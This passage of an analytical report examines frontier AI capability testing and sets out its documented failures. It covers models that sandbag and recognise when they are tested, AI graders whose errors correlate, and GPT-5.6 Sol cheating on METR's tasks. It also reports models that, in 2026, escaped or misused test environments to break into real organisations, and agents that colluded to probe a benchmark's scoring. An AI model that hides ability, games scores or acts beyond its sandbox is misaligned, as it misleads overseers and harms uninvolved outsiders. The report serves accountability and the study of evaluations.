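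The first team made the test harder by trying to make the honest models look suspicious. Both sandbaggers came from a single Meta model, Llama 3.3, and there was only one team of testers, so the results don't give a general detection rate.

Better prompts didn't reliably bring out the models' hidden ability, but training on the test task did so every time, and one worked example was enough. Training on other tasks, where the models weren't holding back, didn't restore their performance.

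These results are better for inability claims than the testers' poor record suggests, because an evaluator doesn't need to decide whether a model was hiding anything to find out what it can do. Training sometimes raised honest models' scores too, which led testers to falsely accuse them of hiding capabilities. But an honest model that improves after seeing one example had also scored below what it could do, which a developer should want to know.

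Most outside evaluators lack the access needed for this training, and they would also need correct examples. The testers could get theirs from a stronger model, but for the world's strongest model, a human expert would have to write them. In tests of weapons capabilities, that expert would have to write down part of a dangerous procedure. Taylor and colleagues add that a model that sandbags for its own reasons might resist the training better than theirs did.

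Training a model not to refuse, as developers do for "helpful-only" versions, is a much weaker remedy. Taylor and colleagues found that it failed to restore the hidden ability. They also warn that such training can accidentally cause underperformance if it removes only the open refusals and the model learns to comply badly instead.

There is little sign that sandbagging has distorted real tests so far. *White Box Control at UK AISI* describes a search through AISI's past test runs across many models and tasks. The researchers found no evidence of sandbagging, although they found some "soft refusals" and some cases where models recognised the test. However, they were looking for overt signs, and Taylor and colleagues' testers missed a sandbagger even though they also read transcripts. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites growing evidence, including work by Apollo Research, that sandbagging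 already occurs.

Whether a model sandbags depends largely on how its developer trained it, so the problem could begin at a single company. But detection is weak at all of them, so if several developers' training led to sandbagging, evaluators with ordinary access would probably miss it in each case.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a capability test may deliberately underperform. IAPS explains that in a test of behaviour, a model may act more honestly or cooperatively than it would in real use. Nearly all the published evidence concerns behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence about what models cannot do.

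In one case, an evaluator could not reach a firm conclusion because the model recognised that it was being tested. Apollo received two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026. According to Anthropic's system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo saw no extreme misbehaviour in preliminary testing, but the model often wrote that it was being tested. Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment "without substantial further experiments". Anthropic released the model in February.

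Researchers usually measure test recognition by counting how often a model mentions being tested. Apollo's figure fell from 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5 to 16 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forkast, then rose again with GPT-6 Astra. A fall could mean that the model notices tests less often or only that it mentions them less often. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) quotes a similar caution from Anthropic, whose own measure improved from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, though other analysis cast doubt on the improvement.

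Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, treat a model's tendency to notice a test separately from its ability to do so, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. They placed four models in a simulated AI laboratory, where each worked as a research assistant and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. In similar work in November 2025, AISI had made its tests more realistic, but models could still reliably tell them from ordinary use when asked.

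Some of those clues come from the evaluator's computers. In an April 2026 post on AISI's blog, its engineers describe running OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in an isolated environment on their research platform. Despite their initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of AISI's recent research. Any sufficiently capable model tested on that platform might have found the same clues, whoever built it.

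Test recognition is partly shared across models, because evaluators leave similar traces in their tests and capable models are good at noticing them. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* cites studies of models' internal activity in which test recognition increased steadily with model size. What a model does after recognising a test depends more on its training. If two developers' models both recognise a test but only one changes its behaviour, only that model's results are misleading.

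Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) proposes letting evaluators examine the model's internal workings. This would help them distinguish a model that hasn't noticed it is being tested from one that has noticed but doesn't mention it. But the internal measures in Taylor and colleagues' experiment also produced false positives, so they would be additional evidence rather than a solution.

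### AI models as graders

Most hacking tests don't need an AI grader, because software can check whether the model captured the hidden string. Open-ended answers are harder to check. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded both companies' models on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether AI judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges graded 39 models on 8,707 difficult questions. Simple agreement is a poor measure of resemblance, because two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree on at least 81 percent of questions. Goel and colleagues corrected for this:

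similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The result is 0 if two models agree only as often as their accuracy predicts. It rises if they tend to give the same wrong answers.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' accuracy. One judge, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67 percent for a much larger Llama model from Meta. The Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51 percent to the small Qwen model's 41 percent. The judges had no answer key, and providing one should reduce this bias.

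In a capability test, this favouritism could lead the judge to raise false alarms about models that resemble it and miss dangerous capabilities in models that don't. The same judge might therefore make opposite errors for two developers. A company whose training data or methods differ from everyone else's is most at risk of a miss.

Judges often make the same mistakes. In Kohli's experiment, in which nine judges were worth about two independent ones, all nine gave the wrong answer on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Keeping only the best judge from each company left seven judges worth 1.9 independent votes, slightly fewer than the full panel. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Groups of ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset.

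Judges' errors might overlap less on long hacking attempts than on the sentences in Kohli's study. But Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as models become more capable, so waiting for better judges may not solve the problem.

Choosing judges for their differences helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by compressing pairs of models' answers to the same prompts, since answers with more structure in common compress better together. Models that differed more on this measure were somewhat less likely to give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. When groups of five voted, the most diverse groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups. The method needs no answer key, so it would suit evaluators who lack one for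 dangerous tasks.

### Two evaluators, one model

These experiments mostly vary one condition at a time. When two organisations test the same model, several conditions change at once, and it can be hard to tell why the results differ. The organisations may even test different versions of the model. McFadyen and colleagues note that AISI tested two pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview. The later version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks, so an evaluator who tested only the earlier one would have reported less capability.

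In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the length of the software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with its standard software. It exploited bugs in the test environment or broke the rules of the task. METR's estimate depended mainly on how it counted the attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
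|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond METR's reliable range |

METR considered none of these estimates robust. A model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly, so counting cheating as failure could miss a capability. But counting it as success could credit the model with engineering skill when it had only found a loophole. For claims about hacking, though, finding loopholes is part of the relevant ability.

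Two evaluators could therefore watch the same attempts and publish figures that differ more than twentyfold. Models other than GPT-5.6 Sol also cheat. In its own hacking tests, AISI found in July 2026 that every model it examined tried to cheat some of the time, with no clear relation to capability. The rate varies between models, and METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks also affects it. Every evaluator needs a rule on cheating, but the rule matters most for the models that cheat most.

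METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not fully automate AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published two weeks later, says the model did not reach even the lower "High" threshold. METR's stated conclusion is consistent with OpenAI's claim but doesn't establish it, because a model could reach High without reaching Critical.

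The two judgements were also not independent. METR's own measurement had failed, so it relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI, along with the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". If OpenAI's benchmark scores were too low, both organisations could have been wrong for the same reason.

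Outside evaluators also drew different conclusions about Claude Opus 4.6, but these were compatible because they were based on different evidence. Apollo ran a short series of tests, which the model often recognised as tests, and thought they could provide little evidence about its alignment. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that the model would sabotage people's work, and could take into account that the model was already in public use. It agreed that the risk of such sabotage leading to catastrophe was "very low but not negligible".

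The clearest agreement between evaluators is between AISI and Irregular on token budgets. They used separate private tasks and measured the budget differently, so a flaw in one set of tasks can't explain both results. Their similar software for long tasks could have caused a shared error, but such an error would more likely have held models back than made them look too capable.

### Whether the reports support their conclusions

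Critics argue that developers' reports often fail to justify their safety claims. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all stated that models lacked dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking without clearly explaining how their test results supported this. The reports often did not say what score would have caused concern, or why. In some tests, developers gave models only one attempt or withheld useful tools, and outside evaluators sometimes found greater capabilities than the developers did. Critics also object that nobody is clearly responsible for checking whether a company ran its tests properly or interpreted the results fairly.

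A low score on a small token budget is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, and readers who aren't told the budget can't judge how weak. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million, which could take it across a capability threshold. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to publish a curve of scores at different budgets instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, readers can see that the test ended before the model reached its limit.

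Some developers have recently addressed part of the criticism. Anthropic published token limits and numbers of attempts for several of its tests of Mythos 5.1. OpenAI gave METR the finished GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version of it, along with the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up its agent software. OpenAI also treated the GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in both biology and hacking, so it didn't need to show that they were below that level.

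Anthropic let METR examine its reasoning as well as its model. METR published two reviews of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, one of the version dated 11 February and one of a revision it received on 3 March. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report to match that revision. This outside review provides some of the accountability that critics wanted, but Anthropic allowed it voluntarily.

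In partial defence of the companies, the reviews also suggest that a conclusion can be right even if the report doesn't prove it. METR agreed with Anthropic overall, though it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It particularly recommended investigating test recognition further. But METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use. A developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't have evidence from public use.

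## The 2026 testing error that affected four developers

Between January and July 2026, a setup error at the testing company Irregular gave AI models live internet access during hacking tests that were meant to run without it. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used that access to get into the systems of real organisations, so one evaluator's error affected four competing developers. The error was in containing the models, though, and a test that fails to contain a model can still measure its ability correctly.

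### How the error came to light

Irregular builds simulated computer networks and asks models to break into them. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the main exercise involved tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get sensitive data out of a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers made up a name for the company and didn't notice that it matched a real web domain. The instructions told each model where to find its target in the simulated network and wrongly said that the model had no internet access.

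In the vast majority of runs, the models stayed inside the simulation anyway. In the earliest known exception, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Other Claude models attacked real organisations from April onwards. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that a Gemini model reached three companies' systems in May, and a pre-release version of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got into a website and changed its database in early July.

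A different accident led to the discovery of the error. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from another test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then decided to search its own records, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It started on 23 July, found signs of internet access and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents.

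The search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six led to break-ins: four runs of Claude Opus 4.7, all against one company, and one run each of Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model. The Opus 4.7 runs had the most serious impact. The model took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's live data.

On 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations. The two it reached had not noticed anything. Irregular told OpenAI about OpenAI's case on 29 July. The developers then informed the public one at a time.

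| Developer | When the break-ins happened | What the models reached | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January, and from April | Three organisations, plus others in the January case | 30 July; the January case on 9 September |
| OpenAI | Not stated | One website | 4 August |
| Meta | Early July | One organisation | By 6 August |
| Google | May | Three companies | 18 September |

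These figures can't simply be added up. Irregular said that several developers' models had targeted the same domain, so the same organisation may appear in more than one row.

In August, Irregular published its own account, which attributed the name clash to human error and said that all the public disclosures concerned the same underlying issue. Irregular also said that it had waited for all the relevant customers to comment publicly, although Google did not confirm its case until September. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) then reported that Irregular had confirmed that all four companies' cases were the same issue and that it had told the developers in late July. In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that the company had not configured the isolation controls for these tests, had corrected the mistake the same day and had been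 under time pressure.

Outside experts criticized the August account. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that the account gave no dates or total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He also found that the account gave three explanations for the name clash: a failed check, an obscure domain that was hard to find, and new domains that might appear after an exercise is written. Irregular's proposal to recheck names continuously would directly address only the last.

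Woodward's distinction matters because Irregular traced the issue to a single exercise, while Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different ones. Both accounts make sense if there were two faults, with the open connection affecting several exercises and the duplicated name affecting only one, which Irregular gave to several developers' models. In that case, correcting only the name would have left models in the other exercises able to attack someone else.

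### Two events with different causes

The Hugging Face incident involved only OpenAI. The test environment was properly sealed as far as anyone knew, but the models got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. METR investigated the incident without payment during its six days at OpenAI. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* summarises METR's findings, published on 26 August: about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 took part in the attack. They were apparently trying to learn how ExploitGym's scoring worked.

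That motive is a stronger reason to doubt the test's scores than anything in the Irregular case. A model that learns how the scoring works might earn points without the skill ExploitGym measures. METR also found that 7 percent of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, which is a problem for any evaluator who relies on transcripts to find out why a model succeeded or failed.

The other event is the July incident in AISI's own hacking tests. AISI allowed internet access so that models could download tools as a human attacker would, and it had asked the developers to turn off their cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It identified 19 actions that it had not authorized. According to OpenAI (2026), its GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them and another developer's models took the rest. AISI stressed that no model had escaped from a sealed environment and that it had found no evidence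 of real-world harm.

| | Hugging Face | Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access intended? | No | No | Yes |
| How models reached outsiders | An unknown software flaw | A connection left open by mistake | Access the evaluator had provided |
| Developers affected | OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| First disclosed | 21 July | 30 July | 4 August |

AISI's tests also had a less obvious problem with independence. AISI was testing competing developers' models in the same period, and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's two unsanctioned actions was to use an access credential that the other developer's agent had left in public. If a model reaches its goal with the help of what earlier models left behind, its score depends partly on which models AISI tested before it.

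### Why nobody noticed for months

The oldest known break-in at Irregular happened in January and went unnoticed until August. Google's happened in May and went unnoticed until late July. AISI began its test on 25 July and discovered the problem on 28 July, when security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. AISI contained the activity within about an hour.

Irregular's explanation is that the incidents were rare and hard to distinguish from the intended behaviour. They occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary security software looks for signs of an attack, but almost everything the model does in a hacking test is such a sign, so what matters is whether the target is real.

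Anthropic reported six such runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, so someone who read 1,000 of the transcripts at random would have had only about a 4 percent chance of picking any of the six. But checking from inside the test environment whether the internet was reachable would have revealed the fault before the first run. Justin Elze of the security company TrustedSec told The Record that this looked like a problem to solve before offering a testing service.

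The developers didn't make this check either. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It usually reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. In the spring it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but its monitoring of AI agents still left a gap around evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Either organisation could have caught the error, but both assumed that the environment was sealed, so having a second one involved provided little protection.

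A monitor can pick up a model's assumption that everything is simulated. Anthropic later ran several of its monitors on the transcripts and found that a new type, which reads the model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to the same conclusion. Its live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught these behaviours reliably.

In the search that exposed the fault, Anthropic saved time by having AI agents decide which transcripts to scan, but the agents overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Staff found these runs in August while gathering material for METR, and so discovered the January case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This found the same four incidents, seven runs in all, and nothing else as serious. The reviewer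 came from the same family as the models under review, so it might share their blind spots, although it did recognise the incidents Anthropic already knew about.

METR has since agreed to investigate all four incidents. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, can be extended, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It withdrew that view in September, after finding that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly to complete their tasks.

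Mythos 5 was the most worrying case. When Anthropic showed it individual pieces of evidence from its run, out of context, the model judged 79 percent of them to come from real systems, but during the run it had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1 percent of its actions. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. The research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped, but it usually carried on when Anthropic replayed parts of the run.

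Irregular, by contrast, does not think the name-clash incident reveals anything notable about any particular model's capabilities or behaviour. Anthropic's account of the behaviour is more convincing because it rests on experiments and reflects badly on Anthropic's own products. The open connection affected all four developers, but how a model behaved once it was outside depended partly on how its developer had trained it, so the shared supplier doesn't fully explain the failure.

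### Whether the scores were wrong

A *containment failure* lets a model affect systems outside its test. A *measurement failure* gives a misleading result about what the model can do. Either can happen without the other. A low token limit can make a model look less capable than it is, even in a sealed environment, and a model can attack an outside company in one run while the evaluator scores all the other runs correctly.

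The six runs that Anthropic first reported are too few to have changed its overall results. Wrongly scoring all of them as failures would lower the success rate across 141,006 runs by about 0.004 percentage points. They could matter more for a single exercise. If a model had ten attempts and spent four of them attacking the wrong company, its score could not exceed 60 percent, but a success in any of the remaining attempts would still show that it could do the exercise.

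The open connection is a bigger concern, because it could have affected runs in which no model attacked anyone. A model with internet access can download tools or look up published solutions, which would raise its score above what it would get in a sealed test. Real attackers have internet access too, so the higher score might be more realistic. When a developer claims that its model lacks a capability, a score that is too high errs on the side of caution.

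Broken exercises are more likely to have caused misses. Opus 4.7 and the research model both looked elsewhere after having trouble reaching their simulated targets. If a target is offline, every model fails, however capable it is. Anthropic said in September that its earlier testing had never covered an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its scope. This suggests at least one of Irregular's exercises may have been impossible as set up. If Irregular gave a broken exercise to several developers' models, they would all have failed it for the same reason, which would be a common-cause failure of measurement. It is unknown whether this happened, or how often.

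In their July and August accounts, Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular did not mention correcting a score, discarding a run or repeating a test. ComplexDiscovery noted that Meta had not released a full incident report. The companies may have checked their results privately and found nothing wrong, but readers of earlier system cards cannot tell whether a result from Irregular came from a sealed environment, an open one or an exercise that no model could have solved. Irregular could settle much of this by publishing how many runs had an open connection and how their scores compared with those of sealed runs.

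The break-ins are unusually direct evidence of ability, because evaluators normally have to infer from practice systems what a model could do to a real one. Here the models compromised real organisations without human help. In Anthropic's case, the runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. But the evidence is limited, because the domain in the name-clash exercise lacked several common protections. According to CTech, Irregular thinks most frontier models could have exploited it fairly easily.

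A developer that had claimed its model could not break into a poorly defended website would have been proved wrong, but most of the claims developers were making by mid-2026 were more modest. OpenAI already treated its GPT-5.6 models as highly capable at hacking, and that September Anthropic claimed only that Mythos 5.1 was below its upper cyber tier. Breaking into weak systems by basic methods doesn't contradict that claim.

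### What the pause cost

The incidents may have reduced the amount of evidence available more than its accuracy. Anthropic stopped its internal and external cyber evaluations and had resumed both by 31 August, less than six weeks later. Irregular paused the evaluations in which OpenAI's models had reached the internet. OpenAI did not say in its disclosure when they would restart, or whether it had equivalent tests from someone else.

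A pause in testing leaves a developer without current evidence only if the developer has a new model to assess. Anthropic had one, Mythos 5.1, which it released by early September with a system card that included no outside test of hacking ability. The timing suggests that the pause contributed to this, but it can't be the whole explanation. Irregular usually finishes its tests in 48 to 72 hours, so there may well have been time for one after external testing resumed. Anthropic still had the four tests it ran itself, which a fault at Irregular would not have affected. A developer that relied on Irregular alone would have had no recent test results to cite.

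The precautions that followed could also affect future measurements. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to seal the environment by default, check that it is sealed before each evaluation, and monitor runs as they happen. The monitor should end the run if a model goes outside its permitted scope. Evaluators must also confirm that each exercise can be solved, which should remove one cause of misses.

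Sealing the environment can lead evaluators to underestimate what a model can do. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, and CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* emphasises the same point. A model that can't download a standard tool may fail an exercise that it would pass if an attacker were using it. Counting every interrupted run as a failure would underestimate ability too. AISI has also changed its default on internet access. If most evaluators now seal their tests, they could all miss the same abilities, and their agreement would look like strong evidence that models lack them. Anthropic allows exceptions where it can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its scope, so the effect will depend on how often it grants them.

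### The advantage of one supplier

Sharing a testing company arguably also made the error easier to fix. Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on a Monday, and Irregular had told OpenAI by that Wednesday. Irregular disabled the faulty exercise, went through its logs and added safeguards to an environment that all four developers used. If each developer had used a different company, and each company had made a similar mistake, Anthropic's discovery would have led directly to only one repair. The other three developers would have had to read about it and wonder whether their own suppliers had the same problem.

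Knowing that the events had a common source also made them easier to interpret. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), it emerged in early August that models from three companies had broken into outside organisations. Someone who didn't know about Irregular could have concluded that the newest models had all learned to escape their tests at about the same time. Constantin argues that because the events came from one badly configured environment, they concern how developers manage suppliers rather than whether four models had become capable enough to escape control. That is mostly right about how the models reached the internet, but it leaves out the reckless behaviour that Anthropic later found.

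This advantage depends on somebody finding the fault. Four large companies were customers of Irregular and any of them could have discovered the open connection, but none did for months, until an unrelated incident at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to look. If they had used separate suppliers, those suppliers would probably not all have left the internet connected, and any that sealed its tests properly would have kept its client's models away from real organisations.

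Fixing the environment for everyone was also much quicker than finding out what had already happened in it. Meta's security team reviewed more than 10,000 records of its model's activity, and Anthropic needed a second, far larger search to be reasonably sure it had found every serious case. The public did not learn that Google's model was involved until seven weeks after Anthropic's first disclosure.

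## When several developers gave up the same inability claim

A mistake at Irregular affected four developers. Developers have also changed their judgements at about the same time without any known mistake by an evaluator. Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each stopped ruling out that its newest model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. A similar but less clear pattern followed for hacking in 2026. The models may really have reached the same level at about the same time, but the companies could also have relied on the same tests or been influenced by one another's decisions.

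A developer that gives up an inability claim isn't necessarily saying that its model has the capability. If it sees a 20 percent chance that the model can help make a weapon, it shouldn't claim inability, but it should still think the model probably can't help. Most of the decisions to give up these claims in 2025 and 2026 reflected this kind of uncertainty.

### Biology in 2025

Anthropic was the first to give up the claim, with Claude Opus 4 in May. Its policy required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it hadn't determined whether Opus 4 had reached this threshold, but could no longer rule it out. The table compares Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet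 4, a weaker model covered by the same system card.

| Test | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with paid participants | 2.53 times the control group's score | 1.70 times | Acceptable up to 2.8; significant added risk from 5 |
| First long virology task | 0.83 | 0.55 | Below 0.50 rules the capability out; above 0.80 suggests it is present |
| Second long virology task | 0.72 | 0.635 | Same as the first task |
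| Questions written by biosecurity staff | Better than experts on 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | Concern from 27 |

Opus 4 reached a threshold for concern on only one of these tests, and its result in the trial was within the range that Anthropic had called acceptable. The trial's groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days on a planning exercise. The control group had the internet, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The control group averaged 25 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent, each with a margin of 13 points. If the control group had averaged 22 percent, the ratio between the two scores would have passed 2.8. Anthropic was therefore reasonable to call the result too close to rule the capability out, even though every participant made critical errors.

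Outsiders helped produce most of this evidence. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the trial, and its biosecurity staff questioned the models for three days. SecureBio and Signature Science helped build the virology tasks. Some outside testers reported that Opus 4's performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before. The British and American government institutes also tested it before release, but Anthropic's system card doesn't include their findings.

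The tests were only part of the reason for the decision. After releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to apply stronger protections to its next most advanced model even if it hadn't established that they were necessary. It wanted practice with them before they became essential, and said it might remove them if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, similarly said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company wasn't certain the model posed a severe risk but hadn't ruled it out.

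OpenAI followed on 17 July with ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse websites and run programs. OpenAI's High threshold covered models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this but would treat it as High as a precaution. Its earlier models had been close to the threshold, and it worried that a model could cross the threshold through a series of small improvements, none of which looked important by itself.

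The improvement was small. On 350 virology questions from SecureBio, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models, all of which beat the human average of 40 percent. Eight SecureBio staff found it roughly as capable as OpenAI's o3 on most tasks but better at finding and combining obscure sources. ChatGPT agent correctly answered four of ten questions that required this skill, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven specialists whom OpenAI invited thought ChatGPT agent had substantial potential to help users, particularly graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, whereas OpenAI's threshold concerns novices.

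The British and American institutes tested OpenAI's biological safeguards but not the model's ability. AISI found seven attacks that worked across many requests, and OpenAI fixed them. OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same treatment the following month.

Google followed on 1 August, when Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had reached an *alert threshold*, an earlier warning level. Google said it needed more study to decide whether the model had reached the threshold itself, which was the ability to significantly assist an actor with few resources, substantially increasing that actor's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. It cited higher scores on three outside benchmarks, including one from SecureBio, and more detailed answers to its experts' questions. It also used outside testers, whom it didn't name.

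Three months later, Google made the claim again. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), further analysis confirmed that Deep Think had not reached the threshold, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not even reach the alert level. However, Google had redefined the threshold in September. Under the new definition, a model reaches it if its help would add expected harm on a severe scale, which depends on more than what the model knows. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on one biology benchmark and about the same on SecureBio's, so the change in Google's position doesn't reflect a loss of ability. Google kept its extra safeguards anyway.

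### Hacking in 2026

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all still claimed that their models lacked dangerous hacking ability, based largely on tests they ran themselves. Anthropic had no formal threshold for hacking but judged that Opus 4 did not have catastrophically risky capabilities. Opus 4 solved 22 of 39 Cybench exercises, the same number as Sonnet 4. ChatGPT agent could not complete OpenAI's two simulated attacks without part of the solution. Google was the most cautious in one respect, since it had already reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro met its alert threshold for hacking.

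When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, it said it expected its models to cross the High threshold for hacking in the near future. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches that threshold if it removes the bottlenecks that limit cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The next model in the series was still below the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card*. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High.

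OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* again describes the decision as a precaution taken without definitive evidence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), where he called GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. A reader of that post would think OpenAI had found the capability, but OpenAI had found only that it could no longer rule the capability out.

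In April, Anthropic went further and withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. This was closer to a claim that the model had the capability. Outside evidence supported that claim, since a pre-release version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks.

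Many people accepted that Mythos Preview was a turning point. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checked this against the public evidence. It found a real jump in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Anthropic was therefore right about part of the leap. However, an attacker needs a flaw to exploit, so the model is less of an advance if it finds flaws at about the expected rate. Epoch's review was also limited as an independent check because it relied on public results, and a fault in a published test could affect the review as well.

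Google kept its claim longer. Deep Think had solved 4 of the 12 hard exercises in Google's main hacking test, and by November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. Google had added 13 harder exercises by then, and Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them from start to finish. Google concluded that the model met the alert threshold but not the critical one. To meet the critical threshold, a model must help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' policies, records the same conclusion for the later Gemini 3.1 Pro.

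Adding harder exercises made sense, because a test that a model has nearly solved can't measure further progress. But a developer that keeps adding them can always point to something its model fails to do. Its inability claim is only as strong as the argument that a dangerous attacker would need the skills in the newest exercises, beyond those the model had just mastered.

Google offered Gemini 4 Argon first to vetted cyber defenders when it released the model at the start of October 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). A staged release like this reduces the risk from a capable model, but it isn't a finding that the model has passed a threshold.

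| Date | Model | Developer's position |
|---|---|---|
| **Biology** | | |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule the capability out |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High without definitive evidence |
| 1 August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Alert level reached; more study needed |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Below a revised threshold |
| **Hacking** | | |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Alert level reached, but not the critical level |
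| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High without definitive evidence |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Withheld from general release because of hacking ability |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Offered first to vetted defenders |

### Did the models reach the same level together?

If the models really became capable at similar times, scores should have risen at all three companies, the companies should have kept the inability claim for their weaker models, and different kinds of evidence should support the same conclusion.

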